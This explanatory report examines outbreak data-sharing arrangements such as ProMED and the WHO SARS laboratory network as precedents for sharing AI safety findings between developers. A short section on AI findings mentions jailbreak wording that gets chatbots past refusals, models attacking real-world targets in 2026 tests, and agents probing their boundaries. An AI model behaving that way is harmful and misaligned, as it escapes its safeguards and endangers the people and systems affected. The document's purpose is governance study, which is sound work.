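# Outbreak data-sharing networks as a precedent for sharing AI findings

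## What scientists share in an outbreak, and what an AI finding is

In outbreak data sharing, doctors, laboratories and governments pass on what they learn about an epidemic, while it is still under way, to people outside their own institution or country. Diseases cross borders and laboratories compete, so over the past three decades scientists and governments have created an open mailing list, a closed network of laboratories, a treaty duty to report, and databases of genetic code with their own access rules. Some people who work on AI safety now study these arrangements because AI developers also make discoveries that rivals and governments may need to hear about quickly.

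### Four kinds of shared material

An outbreak alert is a first notice, often unconfirmed, of unusual illness. It may be a doctor's email, a newspaper story or a rumour on social media. Recipients learn where to look, and hospitals and laboratories can prepare before anyone has identified the cause. According to *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance*, a 2012 review, unofficial reports of this kind had prompted most of the World Health Organization's recent outbreak investigations. Alerts are quick and cheap, but some are wrong. A false alarm can draw staff and money away from real outbreaks, or bring sanctions on a country that has no outbreak.

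Case data record who fell ill, when, where, with what symptoms and after contact with whom. Epidemiologists use them to work out how a disease spreads and how often it kills, and health ministries use them to decide whether to trace contacts or screen travellers. An alert has too little detail for these purposes, and a genetic code provides different information. In late January 2020 laboratories everywhere had the code of the new coronavirus, but Corman, Landt and colleagues (2020) still said in *Detection of 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV) by real-time RT-PCR* that the extent of its spread between people was unclear. Such gaps can last for years. Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease, came to light in 2012. Some years later, Brack, Edelstein and colleagues at Chatham House, a London policy institute, wrote in *Sharing Surveillance Data for Global Health*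 (BRINK News) that its source and route to humans remained unclear, at least partly because of inadequate sharing.

A genome sequence is the genetic code of a pathogen written as text, about 30,000 letters long for a coronavirus. A laboratory can send it anywhere in seconds, and the recipient doesn't need a freezer or a high-security laboratory. In a pandemic, hospitals and laboratories often collect samples, read the code and upload it within 24 to 48 hours, according to Think Global Health, an online publication on health policy. A recipient can design a test or a vaccine from a single sequence, and services such as Nextstrain, which draws family trees of viruses, can use thousands of sequences to spot new variants as they appear. These trees also depend on metadata, the facts attached to a sequence, such as when, where and from whom the sample was taken. Without dates and places, scientists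 can see that a virus is changing but can tell little about where it is spreading.

Physical samples are swabs, blood or virus grown in a laboratory. They are slow to ship and sometimes dangerous, and a government can withhold them, which gives it bargaining power. A recipient with live virus can check whether a drug stops it or a new test detects it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a working test within a week of the new coronavirus's genetic sequence being posted in January 2020. *Initial Public Health Response and Interim Clinical Guidance* records that CDC staff still grew the virus in cells because further studies required it.

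### From a genetic code to a test or a vaccine

Most tests for a new virus use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. The test's designer picks a stretch of the virus's genetic sequence, then orders primers, short strands of DNA that bind at its ends, and a probe, another strand that gives off light as the copying proceeds. A supplier can make the primers and probe from the sequence alone.

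Corman's team, led from the Charité hospital in Berlin, did this without having any of the virus. The team got a head start from social media reports of a virus like the coronavirus that caused SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) in 2002–2003. The researchers downloaded 729 related sequences from GenBank, a US database that anyone can use without registering, discarded duplicates and artificial entries, and drafted tests from the remaining 375. When the new virus's sequence was released on 10 January 2020, they kept the three drafts that matched it best, and on 13 January they gave WHO a protocol. Later checks showed that the two main tests could detect about four copies of the viral material per reaction. The team also ran them on 297 stored patient samples containing other respiratory viruses and, after retesting four weak signals, found no false positives. The team still relied on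 physical samples, using old ones, including SARS virus from the earlier epidemic, in place of the virus it lacked.

A vaccine made of messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries the recipe for a protein to the cell's machinery, is based even more directly on the code. The designer copies the part of the genome that codes for a protein on the virus's surface. A factory produces mRNA with that recipe, the injected person's cells build the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. According to *The evolution and future of influenza pandemic preparedness*, production can begin as soon as the code is known because it doesn't need chicken eggs, in which manufacturers have long grown influenza vaccine. *mRNA vaccines for COVID-19* reports that Moderna delivered its COVID-19 vaccine 42 days after the code was published. The sequence deserves somewhat less credit than that number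 suggests. Trials and approval took most of the rest of the year, and *SARS-CoV-2–Specific Vaccine Candidates; the Contribution of Structural Vaccinology* credits the speed to three decades of earlier progress in vaccine science.

### Why the holder may keep quiet

Early sharing benefits everyone, but much of the burden falls on whoever shares, which gives them a reason to hold back.

Scientists who share data often risk being scooped, meaning that another group publishes first on data it did not produce. Scientific careers depend on publications, and a laboratory that posts its data before writing them up loses its head start over competitors. In 2015 WHO declared that sharing before publication in health emergencies "must become the global norm" (quoted in *Tackling COVID-19 through Responsible AI Innovation*, 2020), which implies that it was not yet the norm. Scientists in poorer countries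 have an older grievance. In the 1980s European researchers published evidence that Liberia was at risk of Ebola, but the papers had no Liberian co-authors and nobody at the Liberian health ministry knew of them, according to BRINK News.

A country that reports an outbreak risks losing trade and travel. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* reports that hotels in China lost 80% of their guests during SARS, and that the world economy lost $40 billion by one estimate. People also stay home because of the disease itself, though, and nobody can cleanly separate that effect from the effect of the announcement. Governments have long feared these losses, and they act on that fear. The first international sanitary conference met in 1851 to coordinate action on cholera while keeping trade open, according to *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19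 border screening*.

Officials have their own reasons not to report outbreaks. One field epidemiologist interviewed for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* had investigated cholera in a municipality that did not want to declare an outbreak because it depended on tourism. Other respondents described politicians who feared for their credibility and staff who had no authority to report. A doctor or laboratory head who reports without that authority may face official punishment, from a reprimand to the loss of their post.

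Reporting an outbreak can benefit countries as a group while costing the one that reports it. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten countries trade with one another and one of them detects a cluster of a new disease. If its government reports the cluster at once, early precautions save each of the ten, including the reporting country, $50 million. The report also scares off tourists and buyers, which costs the reporting country $100 million. The group gains $400 million overall, but the reporting country loses $50 million, so a finance minister who looked only at the national accounts would advise against reporting.

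That advice could change in two ways. First, the other nine countries could each pay the reporter $7 million, or $63 million in all. The reporter would then finish $13 million ahead, and each of the others would still keep $43 million. Second, outbreaks could become harder to hide. Suppose an unreported outbreak comes to light anyway with probability *p*, too late for the precautions to save anything, and the country then suffers the same $100 million loss. Silence then has an expected cost of *p* × $100 million, compared with $50 million for reporting, so reporting is better once *p* is above one half.

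Real governments seem to respond in both ways. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines the meningitis reports that 54 African countries sent to WHO. After an outbreak at the 1987 Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that cost $55, more than many could afford. A country that reported meningitis also risked closer scrutiny of its pilgrims. The share of countries reporting any cases then fell by about 5 percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend. After an international group began supplying subsidised vaccine in 1996 to countries that could show an epidemic, the share rose by about 6 points a year relative to that same trend. Most of the fall came from countries outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries with a history of such epidemics. Such an outside country could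 claim to have no cases and expect others to believe it, which is the low-*p* situation in the invented example.

The evidence that the reward increased reporting is stronger than the evidence that the penalty reduced it. When Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles reports as a comparison, the fall shrank to 3.4 points and became only marginally significant, while the rise remained. The vaccine scheme also came with a standard reporting method, which could have increased reports even if incentives hadn't changed. The researchers reply that a better method should have helped most inside the belt, but the rise was larger outside it. This is a reasonable argument, though they caution that an observational study cannot prove cause.

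### What counts as an AI finding

An AI finding is a result or event that bears on the safety of AI systems and that others could act on. It may be a dangerous capability, as when a developer tests a model before release and discovers that it can break into computer systems through unreported flaws. Other developers could then check their own models for the same capability, and software makers could repair the flaws. It may be a flaw in a safeguard, as when a researcher finds wording that gets a chatbot to give instructions it normally refuses, and the same wording works on a competitor's product. Or it may be an incident. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real-world targets during tests in 2026. A technique that only makes a model cheaper to train does not count, even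 if other developers could use it, because it does not bear on safety.

The definition is deliberately wide so that it includes findings that come before any harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulators and databases differ on whether a near miss is an incident, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists the purpose of incident reports among the questions still to settle. Excluding near misses would leave out useful information. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, may probe a boundary and fail, and nobody publishes it, although other organisations running similar agents would want to know.

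Work on AI risk reporting draws on several features of disease control. Gomez and colleagues call the International Health Regulations, the treaty that obliges states to report serious health events to WHO, the "clearest precedent" for reporting an AI risk before harm occurs. Under the treaty, a state must report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the poor quality of AI incident reports. A rise in recorded incidents may mean more harm per use, more use, or more press attention, and health agencies have long had to act on counts with similar defects. World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a group with Chinese and British co-leads, calls WHO's system a "valuable reference" for AI information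 sharing and early warning, but adds that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions.

None of this work tests whether competing AI companies would share findings as competing laboratories sometimes have. Abraham's team borrows the statistics of disease surveillance and Gomez's team borrows a reporting trigger, and both could be right to do so without solving the incentive problem. Outbreak data sharing is also only one possible model. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposed a clearinghouse for dangerous AI capabilities, loosely based on how security researchers report software flaws. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) models its exchange for AI security incidents on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation.

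A detailed account of a dangerous AI capability may help someone reproduce it. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a proposal about the government institutes that test AI models, lists leaks of such details among the risks of sharing, along with damage to an institute's relations with the companies it depends on. Biologists have a similar worry. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) argues that open access is not always right for a narrow subset of new pathogen data, because AI models trained on it might help design more dangerous viruses.

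### Five questions to put to each case

The same five questions apply to a mailing list, a treaty, and any scheme for sharing AI findings.

1. Who may release the finding? Anyone with an email account can send an alert, but governments hold most national case data, and the person who sees the outbreak first may need a superior's permission to mention it.
2. How fast does the finding travel? The count should start on the day someone knows, because a finished result can sit in a laboratory for weeks before its release.
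3. What does the releaser gain, and what does the releaser risk? Credit, vaccines and money stand on one side, with scooping, lost trade and punishment on the other.
4. Who may reuse the finding, and on what terms? GenBank lets anyone download a sequence. Other databases first require a data access agreement, a contract that sets out permitted use, credit and redistribution.
5. Who can block it? A minister or an employer can stop a finding before it leaves the building. A database operator can do it afterwards: in October 2025 GISAID, the database that protects credit by restricting reuse, stopped its regular coronavirus updates to Nextstrain, according to Think Global Health.

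## ProMED, the open mailing list that first reported SARS

ProMED, the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases, is an email list and website that publishes early reports of unusual disease in people, animals and plants. The scientists Stephen Morse, Jack Woodall and Barbara Hatch Rosenberg founded it in 1994 so that doctors and researchers could warn one another directly. No government runs it or approves its posts, and for almost thirty years anyone could read it for free.

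### A way around the official chain

*Unfettered flow* (Burki, 2023) traces the idea for ProMED to a 1993 conference on biological weapons. At a follow-up meeting the next year, 40 attendees joined an email list for news of odd outbreaks, some of which might turn out to be accidental or deliberate releases.

The founders also had a recent failure in mind. Madoff and Brownstein recall in *Rumors of Pandemic* that AIDS came to light in 1981 only because American doctors had to ask the CDC for the drug that treated a rare pneumonia, and CDC staff noticed that the requests were for an unusual group of patients. By then HIV had been spreading for years, largely in Africa, and almost nobody in the West knew.

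Official reporting was slow because each report had to pass through several offices. Pollack (2007) describes the chain in *Risk Communication and the Community Response to a Bioterrorist Attack*. A local clinic reports to its district, usually once a week. The district reports to the province, the province to the national ministry, and the ministry to a regional office of WHO, which forwards the news to headquarters in Geneva. A report can stall at any of these offices, and a case may never be reported if the patient sees a private doctor or an informal healer.

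A doctor who wrote to ProMED skipped all of those steps. The CDC had its own quick network, Epi-X, but it was open only to about 1,400 designated health officials in the United States. WHO used Epi-X to pass on early information about SARS, though *Early inklings about SARS* (Hitt, 2003) notes that this came relatively late compared with ProMED. ProMED's open list grew from 40 members to more than 33,000 subscribers in over 150 countries by June 2005. The International Society for Infectious Diseases (ISID), a non-profit based in Boston, has run it since 1999.

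### How a report becomes a post

Anyone can submit a report to ProMED and ask it to keep their name confidential. Staff and subscribers also search newspapers, government statements and social media for outbreaks that nobody has reported to it.

A moderator then screens the report. Moderators are specialists in fields such as virology, epidemiology, entomology or veterinary disease, and in the early 2000s each spent three to six hours a day on the work. The moderator judges whether the report is plausible and whether it matters. Whether a very small cluster qualifies depends on the cause. If the report passes, the moderator adds a comment, which may suggest a cause, point to similar outbreaks or list missing facts. The report and comment then go out to subscribers together.

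In the early years, subscribers could not opt out of the animal and plant reports, and some doctors complained. Marjorie Pollack, later ProMED's deputy editor, told Burki that she used to glance past the posts on mad cow disease. When a human form of the disease appeared, she went back and read them.

At a conference, ProMED's staff were asked whether they reported rumours. They said no, but added that on hearing one they might post a "Request for Information", according to *ProMED-mail* (2001), their summary of the session. Subscribers still read about the rumour, but they can see from the label that nobody has confirmed it and that ProMED wants to hear from anyone nearer the scene.

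In November 2003 ProMED published such a request about bird flu in Indonesian poultry. Its source was a veterinarian working in the affected area who feared political and professional repercussions for reporting the outbreak publicly. ProMED called the source reliable but gave no name. Indonesia officially reported the outbreak eleven weeks later, on 4 February 2004. Confidentiality removed much of the personal risk that keeps people quiet, but it also meant that readers could not assess the source and had to trust the moderator.

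Officials sometimes deny a report that later proves right. On 5 January 2004, ProMED relayed a Malaysian newspaper story about bird flu in Thailand. Four days later, the Thai livestock department blamed fowl cholera, a bacterial disease. The health ministry still stepped up its checks for human influenza in provinces where poultry were dying. On 23 January, reports confirmed bird flu in birds and in three people.

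A request on ProMED can help even when it suggests the wrong cause. In May 2000 a veterinarian at Norway's army medical school asked the list's readers whether they knew of cases similar to a heroin user's death from anthrax. Doctors in Britain began to look more closely at deaths among people who injected drugs, which hospitals had rarely reported as unusual. They found an outbreak of more than 100 cases, caused by a different bacterium, *Clostridium novyi*. Investigators later identified cases from before April, which supports Pollack's view that the Norwegian alert revealed an existing outbreak. However, she was describing her own organisation's successes, and four chosen examples cannot show how often a request fails to help.

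### The post of 10 February 2003

On 10 February 2003, Stephen Cunnion, an infectious disease specialist in Maryland, received an email asking whether he had heard of an epidemic in Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong province in southern China. An acquaintance of the sender from a teachers' chat room lived in the city and had said that hospitals there had closed and people were dying. Cunnion searched ProMED's archive, found nothing, and sent the message to the list, asking whether anyone knew about this.

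The evidence was hearsay that had passed from a resident to a chat-room acquaintance, then to Cunnion, and then to ProMED. The message included no symptoms, number of patients or laboratory result. The moderator published it as a request for information under the heading "Pneumonia – China (Guangdong)", and added that the outbreak's cause, its extent and any link to influenza were unclear. The email that Cunnion quoted does not mention pneumonia, so that detail may have come from a Chinese newswire report, which Pollack lists for the same day.

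On 11 February the Chinese Ministry of Health told WHO of 305 cases of severe atypical pneumonia in Guangdong. According to Hitt, the ministry had not notified WHO of the outbreak before. Provincial officials also publicly acknowledged the cases for the first time within 24 hours of the post. The disease was SARS, and by July there had been 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths.

Burki writes that the episode has become a kind of folklore in global health, but the dates alone do not show that the post caused the announcement. Finding and counting 305 patients across a province can hardly have happened overnight, so officials must have known of the outbreak before Cunnion wrote. The news was also getting out by a second route, through the newswire report. The post may still have hurried the announcement. For example, WHO staff subscribed to ProMED and could have put questions to Beijing. But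 Burki, Hitt, Pollack, and Madoff and Brownstein cite no document or Chinese official to show that the post influenced the decision.

The safer conclusion is that thousands of ProMED subscribers heard of the outbreak only a day before WHO received official notice. WHO did not issue its worldwide alert until 15 March, almost five weeks after the ProMED post.

ProMED had a clearer effect on doctors elsewhere. On 11 March it carried a report of a similar illness in a businessman visiting Hanoi and in the hospital staff who had cared for him. Three days later an infectious disease physician in Ontario, who was treating a family with an unexplained respiratory illness, wrote to ask for news of the Hanoi cluster. One member of the family had been in Hong Kong two weeks earlier. Canada's largest SARS outbreak began with that family, and the doctor had suspected a link to Asia a day before WHO's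 worldwide alert. Ontario physicians later credited both ProMED and WHO's own outbreak notices with helping them identify the disease. SARS still infected 251 people in the province and killed 43, and nobody knows how many more would have fallen ill without the warning.

### The post of 30 December 2019

Pollack was the moderator on duty when the next coronavirus appeared. On the evening of 30 December 2019, she found an email from a colleague in Taiwan with a Chinese social media report of an outbreak in Wuhan. She and others spent an hour and a half looking for a second, independent source. In its post that day, ProMED compared the social media chatter with the rumours that had preceded SARS, and asked for the patients' ages and other details, any contacts they had in common, a description of the illness and any test results.

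ProMED's contribution was to bring news of the COVID-19 outbreak to an international audience of specialists, with a comment explaining why it might be serious. People in China were already discussing the outbreak online, so this email was not literally the first news of the pandemic, although a news report republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center (2023) credits it as such. An automated system in the United States issued its own alert at about the same time but rated the outbreak only 3 out of 5 for seriousness. Pollack, who remembered 2003, had decided to treat it as SARS-like until someone proved otherwise. This suggests that experienced moderators are valuable, though a single case isn't enough to show whether they usually judge better than software.

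### How fast, and how accurate

Madoff and Brownstein tried to measure ProMED's record more systematically. They began with the outbreak reports that WHO published between 1996 and 2008 and kept human outbreaks of infectious disease, leaving out food-borne, seasonal and endemic diseases and isolated imported cases. For each outbreak, they looked for matching reports from ProMED and from HealthMap, a service at Children's Hospital in Boston that collects disease news automatically, and compared the dates.

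Across 355 outbreaks confirmed by WHO, ProMED's report came an average of 18 days before WHO's (95% confidence interval 12.2 to 23.8 days). ProMED covered 94.6% of the outbreaks. HealthMap covered all 39 outbreaks in its sample, with an average lead of 12 days. The two services can't be compared fairly on these results because the samples differ and HealthMap also takes in ProMED's reports.

The 18-day figure measures how much sooner the public could read about an outbreak on ProMED than in a WHO notice, not how much sooner anyone knew about it. As Madoff and Brownstein acknowledge, WHO may know of an outbreak, and be working on it, well before it publishes anything. ProMED also reposts government announcements. Suppose a health ministry announces an outbreak on a Monday, ProMED reposts the announcement on Tuesday, and WHO publishes its own notice three weeks after the Monday. ProMED would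 get credit for a 20-day lead, although the news came from a government.

The study also gives no rate of false alarms, and could not have, because its sample included only outbreaks that WHO had confirmed. A list that forwarded every rumour it received would have scored 100% on the same test. To measure false alarms, a researcher would have to start from ProMED's posts and check whether each one corresponded to a real outbreak. Madoff and Brownstein call their results preliminary and describe the ratio of signal to noise as a major problem for such services. They also had a stake in the results, since Madoff edited ProMED and Brownstein directed HealthMap.

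Two recent posts show why such a count would be laborious. On 4 October 2026 ProMED published an item whose title announced a fatal case of pneumonic plague in a laboratory worker in Russia's Irkutsk region. The next day a Russian-language post, listed on ProMED's *Protecting Global Health, One Alert at a Time*, reported a fatal pneumonia in the same region and said that suspected plague had been refuted. If both posts concern the same patient, the first may have been a false alarm, corrected within a day. But the Thai denial of 2004 also appeared within a few days, and it was wrong. A researcher would have to wait for laboratory evidence before counting the Irkutsk report as a real case or a false alarm.

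ProMED can also be late. Its first report on human cases in the 2009 influenza pandemic came on 22 April and cited a CDC publication from the same day. On 1 April, HealthMap had flagged a news story about a strange respiratory outbreak in the Mexican state of Veracruz. On 6 April, a commercial service, Veratect, noted the local health alert in a database open only to its subscribers. Madoff and Brownstein suggest that the early stories caused little alarm because outbreaks of pneumonia are common. They judge that the official system worked well that time and that informal sources played a fairly minor part.

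Most of ProMED's reports came from the United States and Western Europe, where there are more journalists and more information online. Far fewer came from Africa, Asia and South America. ProMED set up regional networks to fill the gaps, including ones for Latin America, East Africa, French-speaking Africa and the former Soviet Union. An outbreak is still unlikely to reach the list if no local reader or reporter writes about it.

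### Who pays for a free warning

ProMED costs about $1 million a year to run, mostly in salaries, stipends and computing. Madoff complained to Burki in January 2023 that philanthropists wanted to fund "new and shiny initiatives" in artificial intelligence, while ProMED went on working much as it always had.

By then ProMED was severely short of money. ISID's *Important Updates to ProMED* (2023), a letter to users dated 14 July, reported that an appeal for $1 million the previous October had raised $20,000. ISID also complained that governments and businesses were copying ProMED's data in breach of its terms and would not help pay for it. ISID had already shut down ProMED's Twitter and RSS feeds to stop automated copying, and it now limited archive searches to the previous month and announced that users would have to log in and choose a paid subscription.

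The letter was signed "The ProMED team", which angered many of the people who did the work. On 3 August, 21 of the 38 editors and moderators suspended their work, and three more soon joined them. In an open letter, quoted in another report republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, they wrote that they had known nothing about the July announcement. They blamed ISID for a lack of support and suggested that ProMED find a new home. Some of their stipends were also overdue.

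ISID's chief executive, Linda MacKinnon, responded the next day in the *Statement on the Future of ProMED*. She apologised for poor communication and admitted the late payments. She wrote that ISID had spent more than a year asking the heaviest users of the data for money and had received none, and that nobody had offered a partnership or an endowment, so subscriptions were "the only viable path forward". The strikers could fairly object to a plan issued in their name, but a new host would have needed the same million dollars a year.

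ISID had promised paid tiers for early 2024 but did not open the new site until 16 April 2025. From 17 May that year, users of the free tier could read five full posts a month, according to ProMED. That August, in ProMED's *31 Years Strong and Still Growing*, ISID conceded that many users were upset and said it wanted a funding model that did not rely entirely on donors.

As of October 2026, ProMED still publishes every day and still issues requests for information, most recently about an unexplained fish die-off in Viet Nam. Its team appears to have shrunk, from 38 paid editors and moderators when the strike began to the 30 experts in 24 countries now listed on ProMED's *Our Team* page. Its output rose from 6,719 posts in 2024 (ISID, *2024 Impact Report*) to 8,447 in 2025 (ISID, *2025 Impact Report*). These totals are a poor guide to the number of outbreak alerts, because many posts may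 be something else. Of the 21 posts on the home page dated 5 October 2026, eight appear from their titles to be research summaries, mainly on drug-resistant bacteria.

ISID still seeks donations as well as subscriptions. Its *Invest in the Mission* (2026) suggests, for example, that $50 could give a health worker in a poorer country access to ProMED. ProMED also now has a free competitor, BEACON, a Boston University service that uses artificial intelligence to scan for outbreaks and trained staff to verify what it finds. BEACON has received $6 million from the university, the National Science Foundation, the Gates Foundation and other donors, according to Boston University. Boston 25 News' *Translates into lives saved* (2026) reports that BEACON covered more than a thousand outbreaks in its first year. Its funding fits Madoff's complaint about what donors like, but also shows that some will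 still pay for open alerts.

Paid access conflicts with the original argument for the list. Madoff and Brownstein argued that it should be open because nobody can predict who will need a warning, and gave the example of emergency doctors in Toronto who suddenly faced a disease from southern China. A hospital that expects to need outbreak news can subscribe in advance, but a doctor with no reason to expect an outbreak probably won't have a subscription and may see only the title of the relevant post.

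## The laboratories that identified the SARS virus together

ProMED's readers learned in February 2003 that people in Guangdong were falling ill, but nobody could tell them the cause. Virus laboratories normally compete to publish first, but in mid-March WHO persuaded eleven of them to search for the cause together and share unpublished results every day. Within a week they had found a new coronavirus, and a month after starting they announced proof that it caused SARS.

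### A closed group and its rules

WHO staff telephoned the laboratories over the weekend of 15 and 16 March, and work began on the Monday. Klaus Stöhr, the WHO virologist who ran the network, gives an insider's account in *A multicentre collaboration to investigate the cause of severe acute respiratory syndrome* (2003). He writes that WHO wanted laboratories with wide experience of detecting viruses, a record of working in WHO-coordinated investigations, access to samples from SARS patients, and the means to prove that a virus causes a disease.

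The eleven members were the CDC in Atlanta, Erasmus University in Rotterdam, the Institut Pasteur in Paris, a group of German institutes, a Singapore hospital, public health laboratories in Winnipeg, London and Tokyo, and three laboratories in Hong Kong. None was in mainland China, where the disease had started, as Walgate points out in *On the Science of SARS*. Stöhr gives no reason for this, but he writes that every laboratory WHO asked agreed to join, so WHO had evidently not asked a mainland one that weekend. Laboratories in Beijing and Guangdong joined in early April, which brought the total to thirteen.

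Members agreed to use what they saw only to advance the joint project, and to share specific data outside the network only with the approval of the laboratory that produced them. A team in Hong Kong could therefore show a picture of a virus to a team in Atlanta, which could use it to plan its own tests but not to write a paper. Stöhr mentions no penalty for breaking these confidentiality rules and says the arrangement required trust. The network also kept its data on cases and samples apart from epidemiological information, to avoid discrepancies with governments' official case numbers.

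The members held a telephone conference every day. On a restricted WHO website they posted microscope pictures, test results, laboratory protocols and the primer sequences for their PCR tests. They also exchanged patient samples, including with laboratories in Rotterdam and Tokyo, which had no SARS cases nearby at first. According to WHO's project page (WHO 2003, in a copy kept by a Chinese university), the advantage was that several laboratories could examine samples from the same patient in parallel and see one another's results immediately. WHO also gave the members full credit on that page.

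### From the wrong virus to the right one

*Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS* reports that WHO's influenza laboratories had already ruled out influenza. The network began by looking for almost any other cause, including bacteria.

On 18 March the German members reported particles that looked like a paramyxovirus, a member of the family that includes measles and mumps, in samples from a patient in Frankfurt. On the same day the Chinese University of Hong Kong shared uncertain PCR results for human metapneumovirus, which belongs to that family, and tests on three more patients came back positive. The two laboratories had used different methods, and their results seemed to point to the same virus family. Two days later WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003) reported publicly that research was now focused on the paramyxoviruses.

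The Rotterdam laboratory had discovered human metapneumovirus, so it was well placed to check for it. It sent a car to Frankfurt overnight to fetch samples, and on 21 March it told the daily conference that all samples from the patients tested in Germany were negative for the virus. The Tokyo laboratory had already examined material from the first patient in Hanoi and found no sign of human metapneumovirus, Nipah, Ebola or several other viruses.

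These negative results mattered because the cause of a disease should be present in every case. The Winnipeg laboratory kept finding human metapneumovirus in Canadian patients. If it had worked alone, it might reasonably have concluded that this virus was the cause. Instead, it could see within days that the virus was missing from patients in Frankfurt and Hanoi. Negative results also spared other members from starting the same search from scratch, although nobody can work out how many days this saved.

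Later on 21 March, the University of Hong Kong emailed the other members that it had grown an unknown agent from two patients. In a blinded test, blood from SARS patients showed rising levels of antibodies to the agent, while blood donated long before the outbreak showed none. Stöhr calls this the turning point. On 22 March, the CDC grew a virus from a patient from Thailand and saw particles that looked like a coronavirus. The next day, it used a stretch of genetic sequence to confirm that the virus was a coronavirus, and posted primers for others to try. Laboratories in Paris and Winnipeg found a coronavirus the same day, and more laboratories did so over the next three days.

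Human metapneumovirus still turned up in some patients, however, so SARS might have needed both viruses. In early April the Rotterdam team infected monkeys with the coronavirus, with human metapneumovirus, or with one followed by the other. The coronavirus alone produced full-blown disease, and human metapneumovirus alone produced a mild cold. Monkeys given both became no sicker than those given only the coronavirus, according to KFF Health News' *WHO Announces Coronavirus as Cause of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*. Stöhr's account instead compares them with the monkeys given only human metapneumovirus, which is less informative.

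The monkey experiments completed the proof. Koch's postulates, the traditional test of causation, require researchers to find the microbe in all cases, grow it in pure culture, reproduce the disease with it in a new host, and find it again in that host. Different laboratories in the network had supplied different parts of this proof. On 16 April researchers from the thirteen laboratories met in Geneva and agreed that the coronavirus caused SARS, according to Dawn's *WHO confirms coronavirus as cause of SARS*. Despite the sharing, the CDC said it would check the Dutch results itself before accepting them as final.

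The network's other task, developing a reliable test, took longer. Its antibody tests worked only from about day 10 or day 20 of the illness, by which time a patient could have infected others. Its PCR tests missed too many cases.

A laboratory outside the network had probably seen the virus first. Enserink (2003) reports that researchers at the Academy of Military Medical Science in Beijing isolated it before anyone else but did not publicise it, because the official Chinese view was that *Chlamydia*, a bacterium, caused the disease. They had pictures of the virus by 26 February, more than three weeks before the email from Hong Kong. The pictures would not have proved the cause, but they would have shown every other laboratory where to look. The network, by comparison, pursued a paramyxovirus as its main suspect for only a few days.

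### Separate papers and competing patents

WHO's *Coronavirus never before seen in humans is the cause of SARS* (2003) announced the result and credited the discovery to all thirteen laboratories. In it, Stöhr said the members had "put aside profit and prestige". The network also published its report in *The Lancet* under its collective name.

The members also published separately, before the joint announcement. *SARS update 11 April* (2003) notes that several papers on the new coronavirus had appeared online that week. They included the University of Hong Kong's study of 50 patients, *Coronavirus as a possible cause of severe acute respiratory syndrome* (2003), and the CDC's *A novel coronavirus associated with severe acute respiratory syndrome* (2003), for which the team had received specimens from seven countries. The Rotterdam team published its proof from the monkeys in *Nature*. Members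 had put off competing for credit by a few weeks at most, but each of these teams still had a finding to publish under its own name.

The British Columbia Cancer Agency in Vancouver, which does not appear on WHO's list of network members, won the race to sequence the whole genome in April. MIT Technology Review's *Thinking like a Virus* (2003) reports that the agency posted the sequence online at dawn on a Sunday so that others would not lose a day's work. The CDC posted its own days later. Neither waited for journal publication, and *Science* later printed their papers one after the other.

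Both agencies also applied for patents, as did the University of Hong Kong. A patent on a sequence could let its owner charge others for using the sequence or shut them out. The CDC and the Canadians said they wanted to prevent that. Samuel Abraham of the Vancouver agency told Brickley (2003), in *Preemptive SARS patents*, "We're making sure the market is not cornered." The CDC's patent attorney, Andrew Watkins, said the agency had decided early on to seek patents without delaying publication. He trusted the Canadians' motives but said of Hong Kong, "I don't think our goals are the same."

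Malik Peiris, who led the Hong Kong team, gave a different account. He said that his team had sent samples to other scientists without seeking a patent, had filed when it became clear that others were filing, and probably would not have done so otherwise, according to The Washington Times (2003). If both sides were telling the truth, each had filed mainly because it feared what somebody else would do with a patent. The applicants had not contacted WHO about their claims. Its spokesman, Dick Thompson, said that patents "don't really concern us". He wanted the collaboration to continue. The network's confidentiality rules, as Stöhr describes them, do not mention patents.

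The dispute could have become expensive, because under US law at the time competing applicants could end up in proceedings to decide who had invented first. After the discovery of HIV, American and French teams fought for years over credit and a blood test, and the presidents of both countries had to agree a settlement. Simon, Claassen and colleagues, in *Managing severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) intellectual property rights*, feared a repeat. Their recent search of a patent database had returned more than 160 hits on SARS, and they warned that a vaccine maker could not know what licences would cost or whether it could get them all. They proposed a patent pool, in which the owners would license their patents to anyone as a single package. By 2005 the four main holders had said they were willing to try.

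One of those four was CoroNovative, a company spun out of the Rotterdam medical centre. It employed all four people who wrote the proposal and paid for the work. They also held shares in the company, including Albert Osterhaus, whose laboratory had completed the proof with monkeys. The patent owners also stood to benefit from cheaper and simpler licensing, though this doesn't make a pool a bad idea.

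There is little sign that the filings slowed research during the outbreak. Thomas Saunders, a patent lawyer, told Brickley that patents took at least two or three years to issue and that anyone could work with the sequence in the meantime. By 2005, SARS products still had no significant market. The patents might have caused more trouble if the disease had returned and several companies had wanted to sell a vaccine.

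### Did rivals cooperate because WHO was neutral?

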